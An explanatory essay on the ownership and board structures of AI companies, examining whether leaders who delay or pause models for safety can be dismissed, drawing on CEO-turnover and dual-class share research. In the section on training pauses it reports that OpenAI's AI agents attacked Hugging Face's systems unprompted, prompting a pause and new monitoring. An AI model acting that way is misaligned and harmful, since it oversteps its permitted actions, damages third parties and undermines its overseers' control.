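# Which ownership structures let AI lab leaders slow down without being replaced

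## Who can dismiss the head of an AI company?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have owners, a board of directors and a chief executive. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta, which owns Facebook; SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI; and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. During 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for the industry to slow down, and both companies delayed models or paused training on safety grounds. Such decisions lose a company money and market position. Whether the people who bear that loss can replace the chief executive who caused it depends mostly on who holds the votes.

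### From owners to chief executive

In a corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The details vary by state. In Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic and many other large American companies, the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts the board in charge of the company's business unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board determine how officers, including the chief executive, are appointed and removed.

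The Delaware courts treat it as a cardinal precept that "directors, rather than shareholders, manage the business and affairs of the corporation". An investor who wants a finished model on sale therefore cannot order its release, and ordinarily cannot dismiss the chief executive who is holding it back. The investor can, however, gather votes against the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and by default the candidates with the most votes win. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove one another, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. Whoever can replace the directors can therefore ultimately decide whether the chief executive stays.

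At some AI companies, a foundation, charity or trust elects directors in place of ordinary shareholders. The board still decides whether to dismiss the chief executive, though accounts sometimes omit this step. For instance, TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* describes a trust that can remove Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which set out the company's plans to sell shares to the public, the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, and the board would then decide whether to dismiss Amodei.

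### Votes and profits

A share normally gives its owner a say in company votes (voting rights) and a claim on the profits (cash-flow rights). Delaware law gives each share one vote by default, but a company's charter can give some shares ten votes and others none. One person can then hold most of the votes while others are entitled to most of the profits.

Take a company with 100 shares. The founder, who is also chief executive, owns 15 of them, with ten votes each. Outside investors own the other 85, with one vote each. The founder then has 150 votes against the outsiders' 85, and the founder's share of the vote is

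150 / (150 + 85) = 63.8%

Suppose a founder owns 15% of an AI company's shares and outsiders own the other 85%. With one vote per share, the founder would have 15% of the votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the outsiders' carry one, the founder has 150 votes for every 85 held by outsiders, and wins every contested board seat even if all the outsiders vote together. If the directors dismissed the founder, the founder could vote them out and seat a board that reversed the decision. A slowdown that took $1 billion off the company's value would cost the outsiders $850 million and the founder $150 million, and the outsiders could not vote to stop it.

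A founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs less than 15% of the equity to keep a majority of the votes. If the founder owns a fraction f of the equity and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder has a majority whenever 10f > 1 − f, which means any stake above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. A founder who starts with 15% could therefore sell more than a third of that stake and still choose the board.

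A *controller* is a person or body with enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Delaware uses a somewhat wider definition for deals in which a controller has a conflict of interest. It covers anyone with a majority of the votes for directors or the right to select a majority of the board. It can also cover someone with as little as a third of the votes who also has managerial authority over the business and, in effect, the power of a majority holder. The founder in the example easily qualifies, as does Musk at SpaceX. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX's cash-flow rights and controls more than 80% of the votes.

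Two further provisions affect how long a majority, or a minority, has to wait. One is the *staggered board*. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (Reder and Onyeador, 2017) describes the usual form, in which directors are divided into three classes and shareholders elect one class each year. On a nine-member board, challengers who won every contest would have three seats after the first annual meeting and a majority of six after the second. They could not speed this up by removing the other directors without cause (some serious fault), because Delaware law doesn't allow that for a staggered board unless the charter provides otherwise. A friendly board would therefore have plenty of time to support a chief executive through a delay of a few weeks. A staggered board would also stop the founder in the example from replacing a hostile board at once.

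Staggered boards have become less common at established companies because institutional investors have pressed for their removal. Adams and Ferreira, drawing on work by Libson and Hannes, link this to the rise of *activist investors*, shareholders who campaign to change a company's strategy, board or chief executive. By their account, founders turned to unequal voting rights because the older defences had weakened.

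The other provision, a *sunset clause*, ends the extra votes on a fixed date or after a named event, such as the founder's death, departure or sale of most of their stake. If it took effect, the founder in the example would drop from 63.8% of the votes to 15% and would need the outsiders' support for everything they could previously decide alone. Without a sunset clause, unequal votes are hard to remove because the controller has to consent.

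### Five structures

Five arrangements recur among AI companies and the older businesses that resemble them.

- A company with *dual-class shares* has two or more kinds of stock with unequal votes, usually to give founders more votes than their stake would bring. Adams and Ferreira put the proportion of American companies listing with such shares at about 10% in 2000 and about 35% in 2025, though they find no evidence that the chief executives of these firms last longer in the job.
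- A *foundation-owned company* is a business whose controlling owner is a self-governing foundation with no owners of its own. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is a well-known case.
- A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires them to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.
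- Under *nonprofit control*, a charity's board appoints and removes the directors of a business. The OpenAI Foundation has this power over every director of OpenAI's commercial company, in which it holds a 26% stake, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports.
- Under *control by a trust*, trustees choose directors without having to own the company in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without company stock, elects a majority of its board.

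Unlike the other structures, benefit corporation status imposes a legal duty and allots no votes. A founder with 63.8% of the votes still has 63.8% after the company becomes a benefit corporation. The duty may give directors a lawful reason to accept a costly delay, but shareholders can still elect different directors, who would have the same duty and might weigh profit against public benefit differently.

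Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation belongs under nonprofit control and not with the foundations that own older industrial companies. Its control rests on a right to appoint directors, which its 26% of the equity would not secure by itself. Companies also mix these arrangements. OpenAI's commercial company is a PBC under nonprofit control. Anthropic is a PBC with a trust that elects most of the board, and its founders hold a bare majority of the votes on most other matters. To find out who could dismiss the chief executive of such a company, one has to check who chooses each director.

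### What a slowdown can mean

A *slowdown* is a decision to delay, limit or forgo training, releasing or selling an AI system for safety reasons, even though this hurts the company. Slowdowns vary widely in size.

The mildest way to slow down is to delay a release. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled holding back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the company was unsure it was safe. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont describes a delay, but the Otago Daily Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). A delay would cost the company less than scrapping the release, since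 a delayed model still earns money eventually.

A company can also restrict who uses a model. Amodei has written that Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one of its most advanced models and limited its use while testing continued (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Customers may not notice such a restriction, but it still slows research at a company that relies on its own models to do it.

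Halting a training run is more disruptive, because it delays whatever the company meant to build next. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone having asked them to. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" without giving a total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of the investigation alone at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also has a permanent expense in its new monitoring, which it estimates uses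 about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes a delay to training, while Johnson describes a delay to release. Both accounts may well be right, because a model that starts training late is likely to be released late.

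The shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This is some evidence that investors do not punish every slowdown, but I think it is weak.

Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and traders may have been buying because of them. Six weeks is also a short delay, and the same investors might react quite differently to a year.

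A company that refuses a contract can face penalties beyond losing it. *The next big power struggle* recounts that Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI systems. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

A company would lose the most by slowing down for a long time while its rivals carried on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary and that no single lab can risk going first. Pauses of two or six weeks are too short to be much of a test of that view.

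### Four tests

A leader who keeps the job may still fail to sustain a slowdown, or may not want one. Amodei wants to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so making him impossible to dismiss would not produce a halt. Adams and Ferreira point out that an arrangement that protects founders whose vision is right also protects those whose vision is mistaken. Protection that holds however well or badly a leader performs is usually called *entrenchment*, and it protects a chief executive who races ahead just as much as one who holds back.

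For a leader who does want to slow down, four tests show how much shelter a structure offers.

1. Who can legally remove the leader? The charter, the bylaws and the law of the state usually settle this.
2. Do those people have an incentive to? Shareholders lose money when a product is late. Trustees without stock do not, though they may have other reasons to want a change.
3. Can anyone force their hand? Employees can threaten to leave, investors can withhold money and governments can apply pressure, all without a single vote. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and used it, yet Altman was back within days after a revolt by staff and pressure from investors. Pressure can also bear on the leader directly. "We can't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, because China would not, as Axios' *Labs are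 begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.
4. Does the decision outlast the leader? A successor can restart a training run on the first day in the job, unless someone else has the power to keep it stopped.

A company can also abandon a commitment to slow down without replacing its leader. Anthropic had committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their deployment, if safety measures fell behind. According to *The next big power struggle*, the company dropped that commitment in late February 2026, while Amodei was still in charge.

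## How often are chief executives dismissed for falling behind?

Large American companies dismiss about 4% of their chief executives in a typical year. Hubbard, Christensen and Graffin counted 98 dismissals in 2,298 company-years at the country's largest firms between 2003 and 2008 (*Higher Highs and Lower Lows*, 2017). Shin, Lee and Bansal found almost the same rate at large manufacturers between 1992 and 2015 (*From a Shareholder to Stakeholder Orientation*, 2022). Roughly 10% to 12% of chief executives leave each year for any reason, including retirement. A leader who slows down at a company with ordinary shares and no controlling shareholder starts with about a 4% annual risk of dismissal, and the risk rises if profits or the share price suffer.

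These rates are estimates, because companies rarely announce that they have fired a chief executive and researchers have to infer dismissals from press reports. Hubbard and colleagues' count of dismissals includes chief executives who resigned suddenly for undisclosed personal reasons, and those who left before the age of 64 and also gave up their board seat. Some of them probably left by choice, and the count probably misses some dismissals that were presented as retirements.

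### Resignations after activist campaigns

*2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues), a summary from the bank Barclays, reports that 32 US chief executives resigned in 2025 within a year of a campaign by activist investors, up from the previous record of 27 in 2024. *CEOs in the crosshairs as activism opens Pandora's box* (Neumann, 2026), which uses data from the governance company Diligent, reports that 6% of the 823 chief executives who left US companies in 2025 did so within 12 months of an activist's demand, up from nearly 3% in 2023. That is about 49 people, more than Barclays' 32, probably in part because Barclays leaves out most companies worth less than $500 million.

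A chief executive who resigns after an activist campaign may not have been forced out by it. Barclays' *2024 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2025) counts any resignation announced within a year of the campaign's launch, whether or not the activist had publicly asked for new management. Activists did so in only 5% of campaigns in 2024. Over 2023 and 2024, 20% of the companies that activists targeted lost their chief executive within a year, compared with normal turnover of 12% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. So about 12 of every 20 departures would be expected without any campaign.

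Even the other eight may overstate what activists achieve, because activists choose companies that are already in trouble. *Bloodthirsty activist investors are set to take down a record number of CEOs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that they typically start a campaign after six quarters of trailing performance. By then, a board may be losing patience without outside help. Cooley's *Shareholder Activism* reports that 18% of US campaigns over the past year began after a change of chief executive.

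The counts may also be too low. Lichtenberg reports that Boeing, Nike, Stellantis and Hertz all changed chief executives in 2024 before any activist campaign began, and Axios' *Activist investors help to oust record number of CEOs* (2025) describes boards acting when a campaign was only threatened. A chief executive may also leave even if the activist loses the vote. In 2025, the investment firm H Partners campaigned against Jochen Zeitz, Harley-Davidson's chief executive and chair. The company won the vote, but Zeitz had already said he would retire by the end of the year.

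Few fights for board seats end with the company losing a shareholder vote. Investors launched 57 such fights at US companies in the first ten months of 2025. Eight reached a vote, and companies won five of those, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Recent Evolution of Shareholder Activism in the United States*. One company that lost was Air Products, an industrial gas company that had trailed its competitors for years. The activist fund Mantle Ridge won three of the four seats it sought and unseated the chief executive. Most activists negotiate for seats instead. Alsheimer, Harris and colleagues found in *2025 Shareholder Activism Trends and What to Expect in 2026* that many such settlements quickly led to the chief executive's resignation, even where the activist had not targeted that person. A leader who held back a model would therefore have more reason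 to fear a settlement that added two or three directors than a lost vote.

Counts of activist campaigns vary. For 2025, Rossman and colleagues counted 255 worldwide, while Lazard's *Annual Review of Shareholder Activism 2025* (2026) counted 297. For the first half of 2026, some counts rose from a year earlier and others fell. Barclays (2026) counted 136 campaigns, up from 130, and Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) counted 184, up 20%. Bloomberg's *H1 2026 Global Activism Review* (2026) counted 390, down by one, and LSEG's *Global Shareholder Activism Review* (2026) counted 375, down 26%. The totals depend on which companies and demands qualify. For example, LSEG's includes 37 campaigns by one person, John Chevedden.

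The shift in targets probably matters more for AI companies than the totals. Barclays found that a record 52% of campaigns in the first half of 2026 targeted industrial and technology companies, as activists looked for winners and laggards in AI. LSEG names Alphabet as the largest target by market value. Glenn Welling, who runs the activist fund Engaged Capital, told Neumann's publication that a chief executive who falls far enough behind in the "AI arms race" is "probably not going to make it". Welling was talking about businesses that use AI, and falling behind would presumably be worse for a company that sells little besides AI.

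### How much poor returns matter

Poor financial performance is the best-documented cause of dismissal, though it explains only a small part of the variation in who is dismissed. Shin and colleagues studied 845 chief executives at 217 large manufacturers. In 1992–2001, profits one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) below average raised the dismissal rate by 79%. Starting from 4% a year, that would be about 7%, and most leaders with bad results still kept their jobs.

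Publicly traded companies react more strongly to poor performance than private ones. *CEO Turnover–Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms* (Gao, Harford and Li, 2017) compared 5,342 public American companies with 2,300 large private ones between 2001 and 2011. Each year, 9.6% of the public companies changed chief executive, against 7.9% of the private ones. The gap widened to about three percentage points after adjusting for size, profits, debt and other factors.

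Gao and colleagues found that a middling company is more likely to change its chief executive when its return on assets (its profit as a share of what it owns) falls by nine percentage points, to the edge of the bottom quarter. The chance rises by 1.5 percentage points at a public company and by 0.9 at a private one.

By the study's own classification, public and private companies each forced out about 3% of their chief executives a year. Nearly all of the higher turnover at public companies came from departures that looked voluntary. Forced departures did rise more steeply with bad results at public companies. An earlier study by Coles, Lemmon and Naveen, which Gao and colleagues discuss, found no such difference among the large companies on a 1994 *Forbes* list.

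Anthropic moved from private to public ownership in November 2026. For a company with ordinary shares, this evidence would suggest that such a move modestly increases a chief executive's risk of being dismissed for disappointing results. However, the private companies in the study were established businesses with audited accounts, not fast-growing AI developers.

### When the money went to a good cause

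When a leader slows down for safety, the board may also see the lost income as the leader's own choice. The closest evidence comes from research on corporate social responsibility, which is what a company does for its employees, its community or the environment beyond what the business needs.

Hubbard and colleagues tested whether such efforts protect a chief executive or count against them. They rated 441 companies from the *Fortune* 500 list on treatment of employees, community relations, diversity, environment and products, subtracting weaknesses from strengths. They then compared each company's share return with that of its industry and estimated the chance of dismissal in the following year. Their statistical model includes an interaction term, which allows the effect of the rating to depend on returns. One extra point on the rating changes the model's risk score by

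−0.006 − 0.174 × *r*

where *r* is the company's return minus its industry's, written as a decimal. A negative result lowers the chance of dismissal and a positive one raises it. The sign changes when the shares trail the industry by about 3.4 percentage points, although the −0.006 is too imprecise to make much of the exact threshold. Above it a good record helps the chief executive, and below it the same record does harm.

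The table gives the estimated yearly chance of dismissal for companies one standard deviation below and above the average rating.

| Share return compared with industry | Low social rating | High social rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| About 59 points behind | 4.82% | 14.7% |
| About 31 points behind | 4.15% | 7.64% |
| About 26 points ahead | 3.05% | 1.42% |
| About 54 points ahead | 2.60% | about 0.5% |

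(The published figure in the last cell is 0.050%, apparently a misprint, because the paper also describes the change as an 81% reduction.)

The top row shows a large effect, but very few companies trail their industry by 59 points in a year. A simpler comparison in a footnote gives a much smaller effect. Among companies with below-median returns, boards dismissed 6.6% of the chief executives with above-median social ratings and 5.2% of the rest. Among companies with above-median returns, the rates were 2.5% and 2.8%. If the pattern is causal, a high social rating does raise the risk of dismissal when returns are low, but it comes nowhere near tripling it.

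The pattern held when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, and when they added controls such as the chief executive's age and shareholding. It disappeared, as it should have, when they looked at voluntary departures. These checks help rule out other explanations, but 98 dismissals is a small number from which to estimate an effect that depends on two factors.

Shin and colleagues, whose data run to 2015, present the bigger challenge. They confirmed the penalty for earlier years but found that it later reversed. In 1992–2001, low profits raised the dismissal rate by 171.5% at companies with many social strengths and by 69.8% at companies with an average number. In 2006–2015, the increases were 44.7% and 103%, respectively, so a good social record now gave chief executives some protection. Using a rating like the one Hubbard and colleagues used, they date the reversal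 to about 2010.

Their explanation is that boards judge a struggling chief executive by what respectable companies are doing at the time. Mass layoffs showed the opposite trend, protecting chief executives with poor profits from dismissal in the 1990s but making their dismissal more likely by 2006–2015.

If Shin and colleagues are right, a safety delay puts a chief executive's job at less risk when other AI companies are delaying too. A board would find it harder to blame a chief executive for a pause that the company's main competitor had also announced. If a company slowed down alone, its leader might be treated somewhat like socially minded chief executives were in the 1990s.

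Neither study measured anything quite like a safety delay. Social programmes are usually spread over many years and have no obvious effect on a single year's returns. Hubbard and colleagues found no sign that higher ratings led to lower returns in their sample. Withholding a finished model directly reduces sales, and everyone knows who made the decision. I therefore expect a long delay to be riskier for a chief executive than an expensive volunteering scheme. A pause of a few weeks might not affect the annual return enough to matter.

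The risk builds up if the slowdown lasts. Suppose a highly rated company's shares trail the industry by 31 points each year for three years, and the yearly chance of dismissal stays at 7.64%. The chance that the board dismisses its chief executive at some point is then

1 − (1 − 0.0764)³ = 21.2%

At the ordinary rate of 4.3% a year, the chance of dismissal within three years would be about 12%. This is only a rough guide, since a board would probably be more likely to dismiss a chief executive after a third bad year than after the first.

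### Discipline or short-termism?

People disagree about whether this pressure does any good. One view is that it removes bad managers who would otherwise stay too long. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lel, Miller and Reisel, who found that public European companies were significantly more likely than private ones to replace top managers who performed poorly, and concluded that stock markets help keep managers in check. Air Products fits this account fairly well, as its chief executive had been in the job for a decade while the company fell behind.

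The opposing view is that public shareholders react too quickly to bad news. In the late 1980s, the economist Jeremy Stein argued that shareholders who cannot see a company's long-term prospects put too much weight on current earnings, and that managers who fear a takeover respond by neglecting investments that would pay off later. Gao and colleagues found some support for this view. Among public companies, those with more short-term investors changed chief executives more often, and those decisions depended more on performance. After a change, profits also improved less at public companies than at private companies with similar earlier results, the opposite of what one would expect if private owners were simply too slow to act.

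Private owners had the power to act. The five largest outside shareholders held 49% of the average private company, compared with 18% of the average public one. Gao and colleagues call their results on performance after a change suggestive, not conclusive, and another possible explanation is that private owners know more about their companies. They also discuss a study by Cornelli and Karakaş of British companies that private equity funds had bought out. Turnover fell after the buyouts and became less sensitive to performance, which Cornelli and Karakaş attribute to close monitoring and inside information.

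When a chief executive holds back a model, outside shareholders see that it is late but usually cannot inspect it, so they cannot easily tell whether it is dangerous or just doesn't work very well. A board with access to the test results can tell the difference, which makes it a better judge of a safety delay than the market is.

Even a perfectly patient and well-informed investor could want to replace a chief executive who slows down. The case against short-termism assumes that patience eventually makes shareholders money, but a slowdown may never pay them back. If it prevents a disaster, most of the benefit goes to people who own no stock in the company, while competitors keep the customers they won in the meantime.

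## Do extra votes keep founders in office?

Dual-class shares could protect a founder who wants to slow down, but founders who hold them do not always stay in office. Critics and defenders of these shares mostly agree that they keep founders in the job, and disagree about whether that is good for the company. When the ride-hailing company Lyft listed in 2019, its two founders had 20 votes per share and about 48% of the votes between them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, warned that the founders would govern "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity". Four years later Logan Green, the co-founder who was chief executive, handed the job to an outsider.

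*CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) examines whether Lyft was an exception. It finds that chief executives at dual-class companies stay longer, but only because their companies are acquired less often. Dual-class boards replace their chief executives about as often as other boards do.

### Fewer takeovers, similar replacement

The study covers 79 venture-backed American companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 and gave insiders shares with extra votes. Aran and colleagues matched each one with two companies that had ordinary shares and were similar in market value, assets, workforce, industry and year of listing. They then followed the person who was chief executive when each company listed, until July 2025.

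By that date 75 of the 237 chief executives were still in office. An average of completed tenures would leave them out, so the researchers used survival analysis, which counts an unfinished tenure as lasting at least as long as it has so far. The median chief executive stayed for 5.6 years after the company listed if it had dual-class shares, and 4.4 years if it had ordinary shares.

The chief executives in the study lost their jobs in two main ways. Some resigned or were replaced by the board, and others lost their position when another company bought theirs. Each kind of exit prevents the other, since a board can't dismiss someone in year four if a buyer took over the company in year two. Statisticians call these *competing risks*. To find the chance of leaving by one route within *t* years, they add up, for each year *s*,

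(share still in office at the start of year *s*) × (proportion of those who leave by that route during year *s*)

Aran and colleagues' average rates show how this works. In a typical year, 7.0% of the chief executives at dual-class companies resigned or lost the job to a replacement, and another 3.1% left because of a sale or, rarely, a bankruptcy. With ordinary shares the figures were 7.6% and 6.2%. If those rates stayed constant, the position after five years would be:

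| After five years | Dual-class shares | Ordinary shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| Still in office | 58.7% | 47.6% |
| Resigned or replaced | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| Company sold or bankrupt | 12.7% | 23.5% |

The study's own estimates, which let the rates vary from year to year, follow the same pattern, with a statistically significant difference in sales and a negligible one in replacement.

Protection from takeovers is the benefit of dual-class shares with the best evidence behind it. It could matter to a leader who slows down. If the delay lowered the share price, a buyer could otherwise acquire the company cheaply, replace the chief executive and release the model. But this protection is worth very little to Meta and SpaceX, the two AI developers that rely most on dual-class shares, because hardly anyone could afford to buy either company. SpaceX listed at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

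Extra votes did not noticeably protect chief executives from poor results either. At dual-class companies, the estimated chance of losing the chief executive in the following year was 19.2% if the shares had been in the bottom fifth for performance against their industry, and 4.1% if they had been in the top fifth. At companies with ordinary shares, the figures were 17.6% and 5.0%. Aran and colleagues estimate that poor performance caused 66% of the departures at dual-class companies and 59% at the others.

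The margin of error on the seven-point gap runs from −46 to +56 points, so the true effect could be large in either direction. Because the comparison includes only 79 dual-class companies, its failure to find protection is weak evidence that there is none.

Adams and Ferreira provide better evidence, because their sample includes 466 dual-class companies of all kinds that listed between 2000 and 2025. Over the first ten years after listing, a chief executive could expect to spend 6.24 years in the job at a dual-class company and 6.53 years at one with ordinary shares. Founders could expect to stay about seven weeks longer at dual-class companies, with a margin of error from six months less to nine months more. Companies that are acquired usually drop out of the data, and their chief executives are not counted as having left. The figures therefore measure roughly what Aran and colleagues call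 replacement, and the two studies agree.

Being a founder made a clearer difference to tenure. Founders served 1.12 years longer than other chief executives over the same decade, whatever kind of shares the company had. Because founders run dual-class companies more often, it is easy to mistake the founder's effect on tenure for an effect of the shares.

One of Adams and Ferreira's comparisons does support the common view that extra votes keep founders in office. Among companies still in the data seven years after listing, 75% of founder chief executives at dual-class companies were still in the job, compared with 67% at companies with ordinary shares. The gap is modest, and the comparison excludes companies that failed or were bought in the meantime.

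### Few of these founders had control

Many chief executives of dual-class companies do not hold the extra votes, which may belong to a parent company, a family or early investors. The chief executive controls less than 10% of the votes in nearly 60% of dual-class listings, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Do Companies Going Public Choose Controversial Governance Structures* (2022).

Founders led more of the companies in Aran and colleagues' study, serving as chief executive at 89% of them. But the average chief executive had 25.6% of the votes, and only 11 of the 79 had a majority. Venture capital funds held 37% of the votes on average, because they often owned high-vote shares too. A typical founder in the study could therefore lose a vote if the funds and a few other shareholders voted together.

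This limits what we can learn from the study about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, or Musk. Eleven companies are too few to estimate how often a founder with a majority loses the job. Adams and Ferreira's larger sample has a similar problem, because it groups companies by whether they have unequal votes, not by who holds them. They found only 21 founders who were still chief executive 11 years after a dual-class listing, and eight after 15 years. More than 14 years after Facebook's listing, Zuckerberg is one of very few founders to have stayed that long.

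In an earlier version of their study, Aran and colleagues found that chief executives with a larger share of the votes were less likely to leave, even short of a majority. Those with less than 5% of the votes had a 21.4% chance of leaving in a given year, compared with 9.2% for those with more. Over three years, that would be about 51% and 25%. Above 10%, additional votes made little difference.

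This result could mean that a modest block of votes protects a leader, or only that founders stay longer than hired chief executives. A 5% threshold comes close to separating the two groups, since the median founder who ran a company with ordinary shares had 6.9% of the votes and the median hired chief executive had 3.1%. The figures also include departures caused by takeovers. In the latest version of the study, which adjusts for age, company size and other factors, chief executives with more votes were somewhat less likely to leave, but the difference was not statistically significant.

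The votes that venture capital funds held when the company went public were a better predictor. The more they held, the more likely the chief executive was to leave. These funds usually have board seats and know the company well, so they are well placed to press for a change. A founder who wants to hold back a model should probably worry less about the exact size of their own stake than about who else has votes.

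Sunset clauses made little practical difference to most founders in the study. Of the 37 companies whose extra votes were due to expire on a fixed date, 21 changed chief executive before that date, all with at least two and a half years to go. Chief executives at companies with such a clause had a shorter median tenure, 4.3 years compared with 6.6 at companies without one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

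### The contrary result from the 1990s

Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), in *What's in a vote?*, found instead that companies with dual-class shares were less likely to change chief executive. They followed companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, including 253 with dual-class shares. Within five years, 58% of the dual-class companies had changed chief executive, compared with almost 62% of the rest. That gap was not statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for size, venture capital backing and other differences. After the adjustment, a change was about 6.5% more likely at companies with a single class of shares.

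At companies with ordinary shares, poor returns tended to come before the board replaced the chief executive. At dual-class companies, replacement by the board was unrelated to earlier returns, and poor returns came before takeovers instead. Boards there seem to have left struggling chief executives in place until a buyer came along. In the published abstract, Smart and colleagues report more broadly that turnover depended on performance only at companies with ordinary shares.

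The two studies probably disagree because they looked at different kinds of company. Adams and Ferreira note that many of the dual-class listings of the 1990s were *carve-outs*, in which a parent company sells part of a subsidiary to the public, and few were technology companies led by founders. A parent with most of the votes may have its own reasons for keeping a subsidiary's chief executive, regardless of the share price.

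Some of the other companies had founders in firm control. Smart and colleagues' main example is Finish Line, a retail chain whose three founders had a claim on 12.8% of the profits but held 57.9% of the votes, so nobody else could have removed them. In Aran and colleagues' sample, by contrast, venture capital funds usually had both the votes and the board seats to push a founder out. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but if it is correct, extra votes protect chief executives when they give them control and do much less otherwise. Meta's and SpaceX's voting control looks more like Finish Line's than like that of the average company in Aran and colleagues' sample.

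### How founders with extra votes leave

Even founders with a large block of votes sometimes leave office. Aran and colleagues looked at 31 chief executives of dual-class companies who resigned, were replaced or left because of illness. On average they held 36.1% of the votes when they left, and 18 held more than a quarter.

Some of this may reflect which founders get extra votes. Founders who expect trouble with investors have a good reason to bargain for extra votes, so founders at high risk of removal would be overrepresented among those who have them. This could hide a real protective effect. Investors may also grant extra votes to founders they consider indispensable and would have kept anyway, which would make the votes look more protective than they are. Aran and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could observe, but nobody knows how well the two biases cancel out.

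Other founders leave because it is in their interest. The average chief executive of a dual-class company in the study owned 15.9% of the equity, so staying too long could lose them a lot of money. When such a company announced that its chief executive was leaving, its shares rose on average by about 4% more than market movements would predict, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. At a company worth $3.7 billion, about the median for the group, a 4% rise would add about $24 million to the value of a 15.9% stake.

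Extra votes may even make it easier for a founder to step down. Adams and Ferreira discuss a model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner in which a founder and a more capable successor both want the successor in charge. With ordinary shares, the successor has to buy a large stake to gain control. The founder knows more about the company's prospects and can hold out for a higher price, so the deal may collapse. If votes are separate from profits, the founder can hand over control and keep their investment.

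Departing founders often keep a good deal of influence. Of the 31 in the study, 16 became chair of the board, and four later returned as chief executive. By July 2025, 35% were still officers or directors, compared with 11% of those who had left companies with ordinary shares. For a slowdown, this influence could matter more than keeping the job. A founder who leaves with a majority of the votes can still replace directors who abandon the slowdown, while one who leaves with 20% can only try to persuade them.

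A founder with extra votes can outvote new investors but can't make them invest, so a company's need for money can also force the founder out. Aran and colleagues suggest that extra votes protect founders while returns are good, but protect them much less when the company has to ask outsiders for funding.

Uber is the best-known example. In June 2017, after months of scandal over sexual harassment and the company's culture, five large investors demanded in a letter that Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, resign. Uber was still private and losing billions of dollars a year. Kalanick resigned within a day but stayed on the board.

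Kalanick does not appear to have held a majority of the votes, although some news reports at the time said he did, so this is probably not a case of a controlling shareholder giving way. When Benchmark, a venture capital firm and one of the five investors, sued him that August, it put his holding at about 10% of the shares and 16% of the votes. Benchmark had about 13% of the shares and 20% of the votes. Extra votes had raised both holdings by roughly the same proportion, so they gave Kalanick almost no advantage over the investor that most wanted him gone.

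Kalanick had obtained the right to fill three board seats in 2016. In September 2017 he used it to appoint two directors without consulting the rest of the board. The board then agreed to move to one vote per share as part of a deal that brought in the Japanese investor SoftBank. Kalanick lost his protection within months of resigning, and the company's need for investors contributed to both the resignation and the loss.

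Uber's investors were reacting to misconduct, not caution, so the case offers little evidence about whether investors would remove a founder over safety, but it does show how they could. An AI founder with 16% of the votes who paused training shortly before a funding round would be in much the same position as Kalanick.

### Zuckerberg and Musk

Zuckerberg's position is much stronger. According to a 2022 commentary that Aran and colleagues quote, he held more than 57% of Meta's votes and could lose his job only by voting himself out. He owns roughly 13% of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each.

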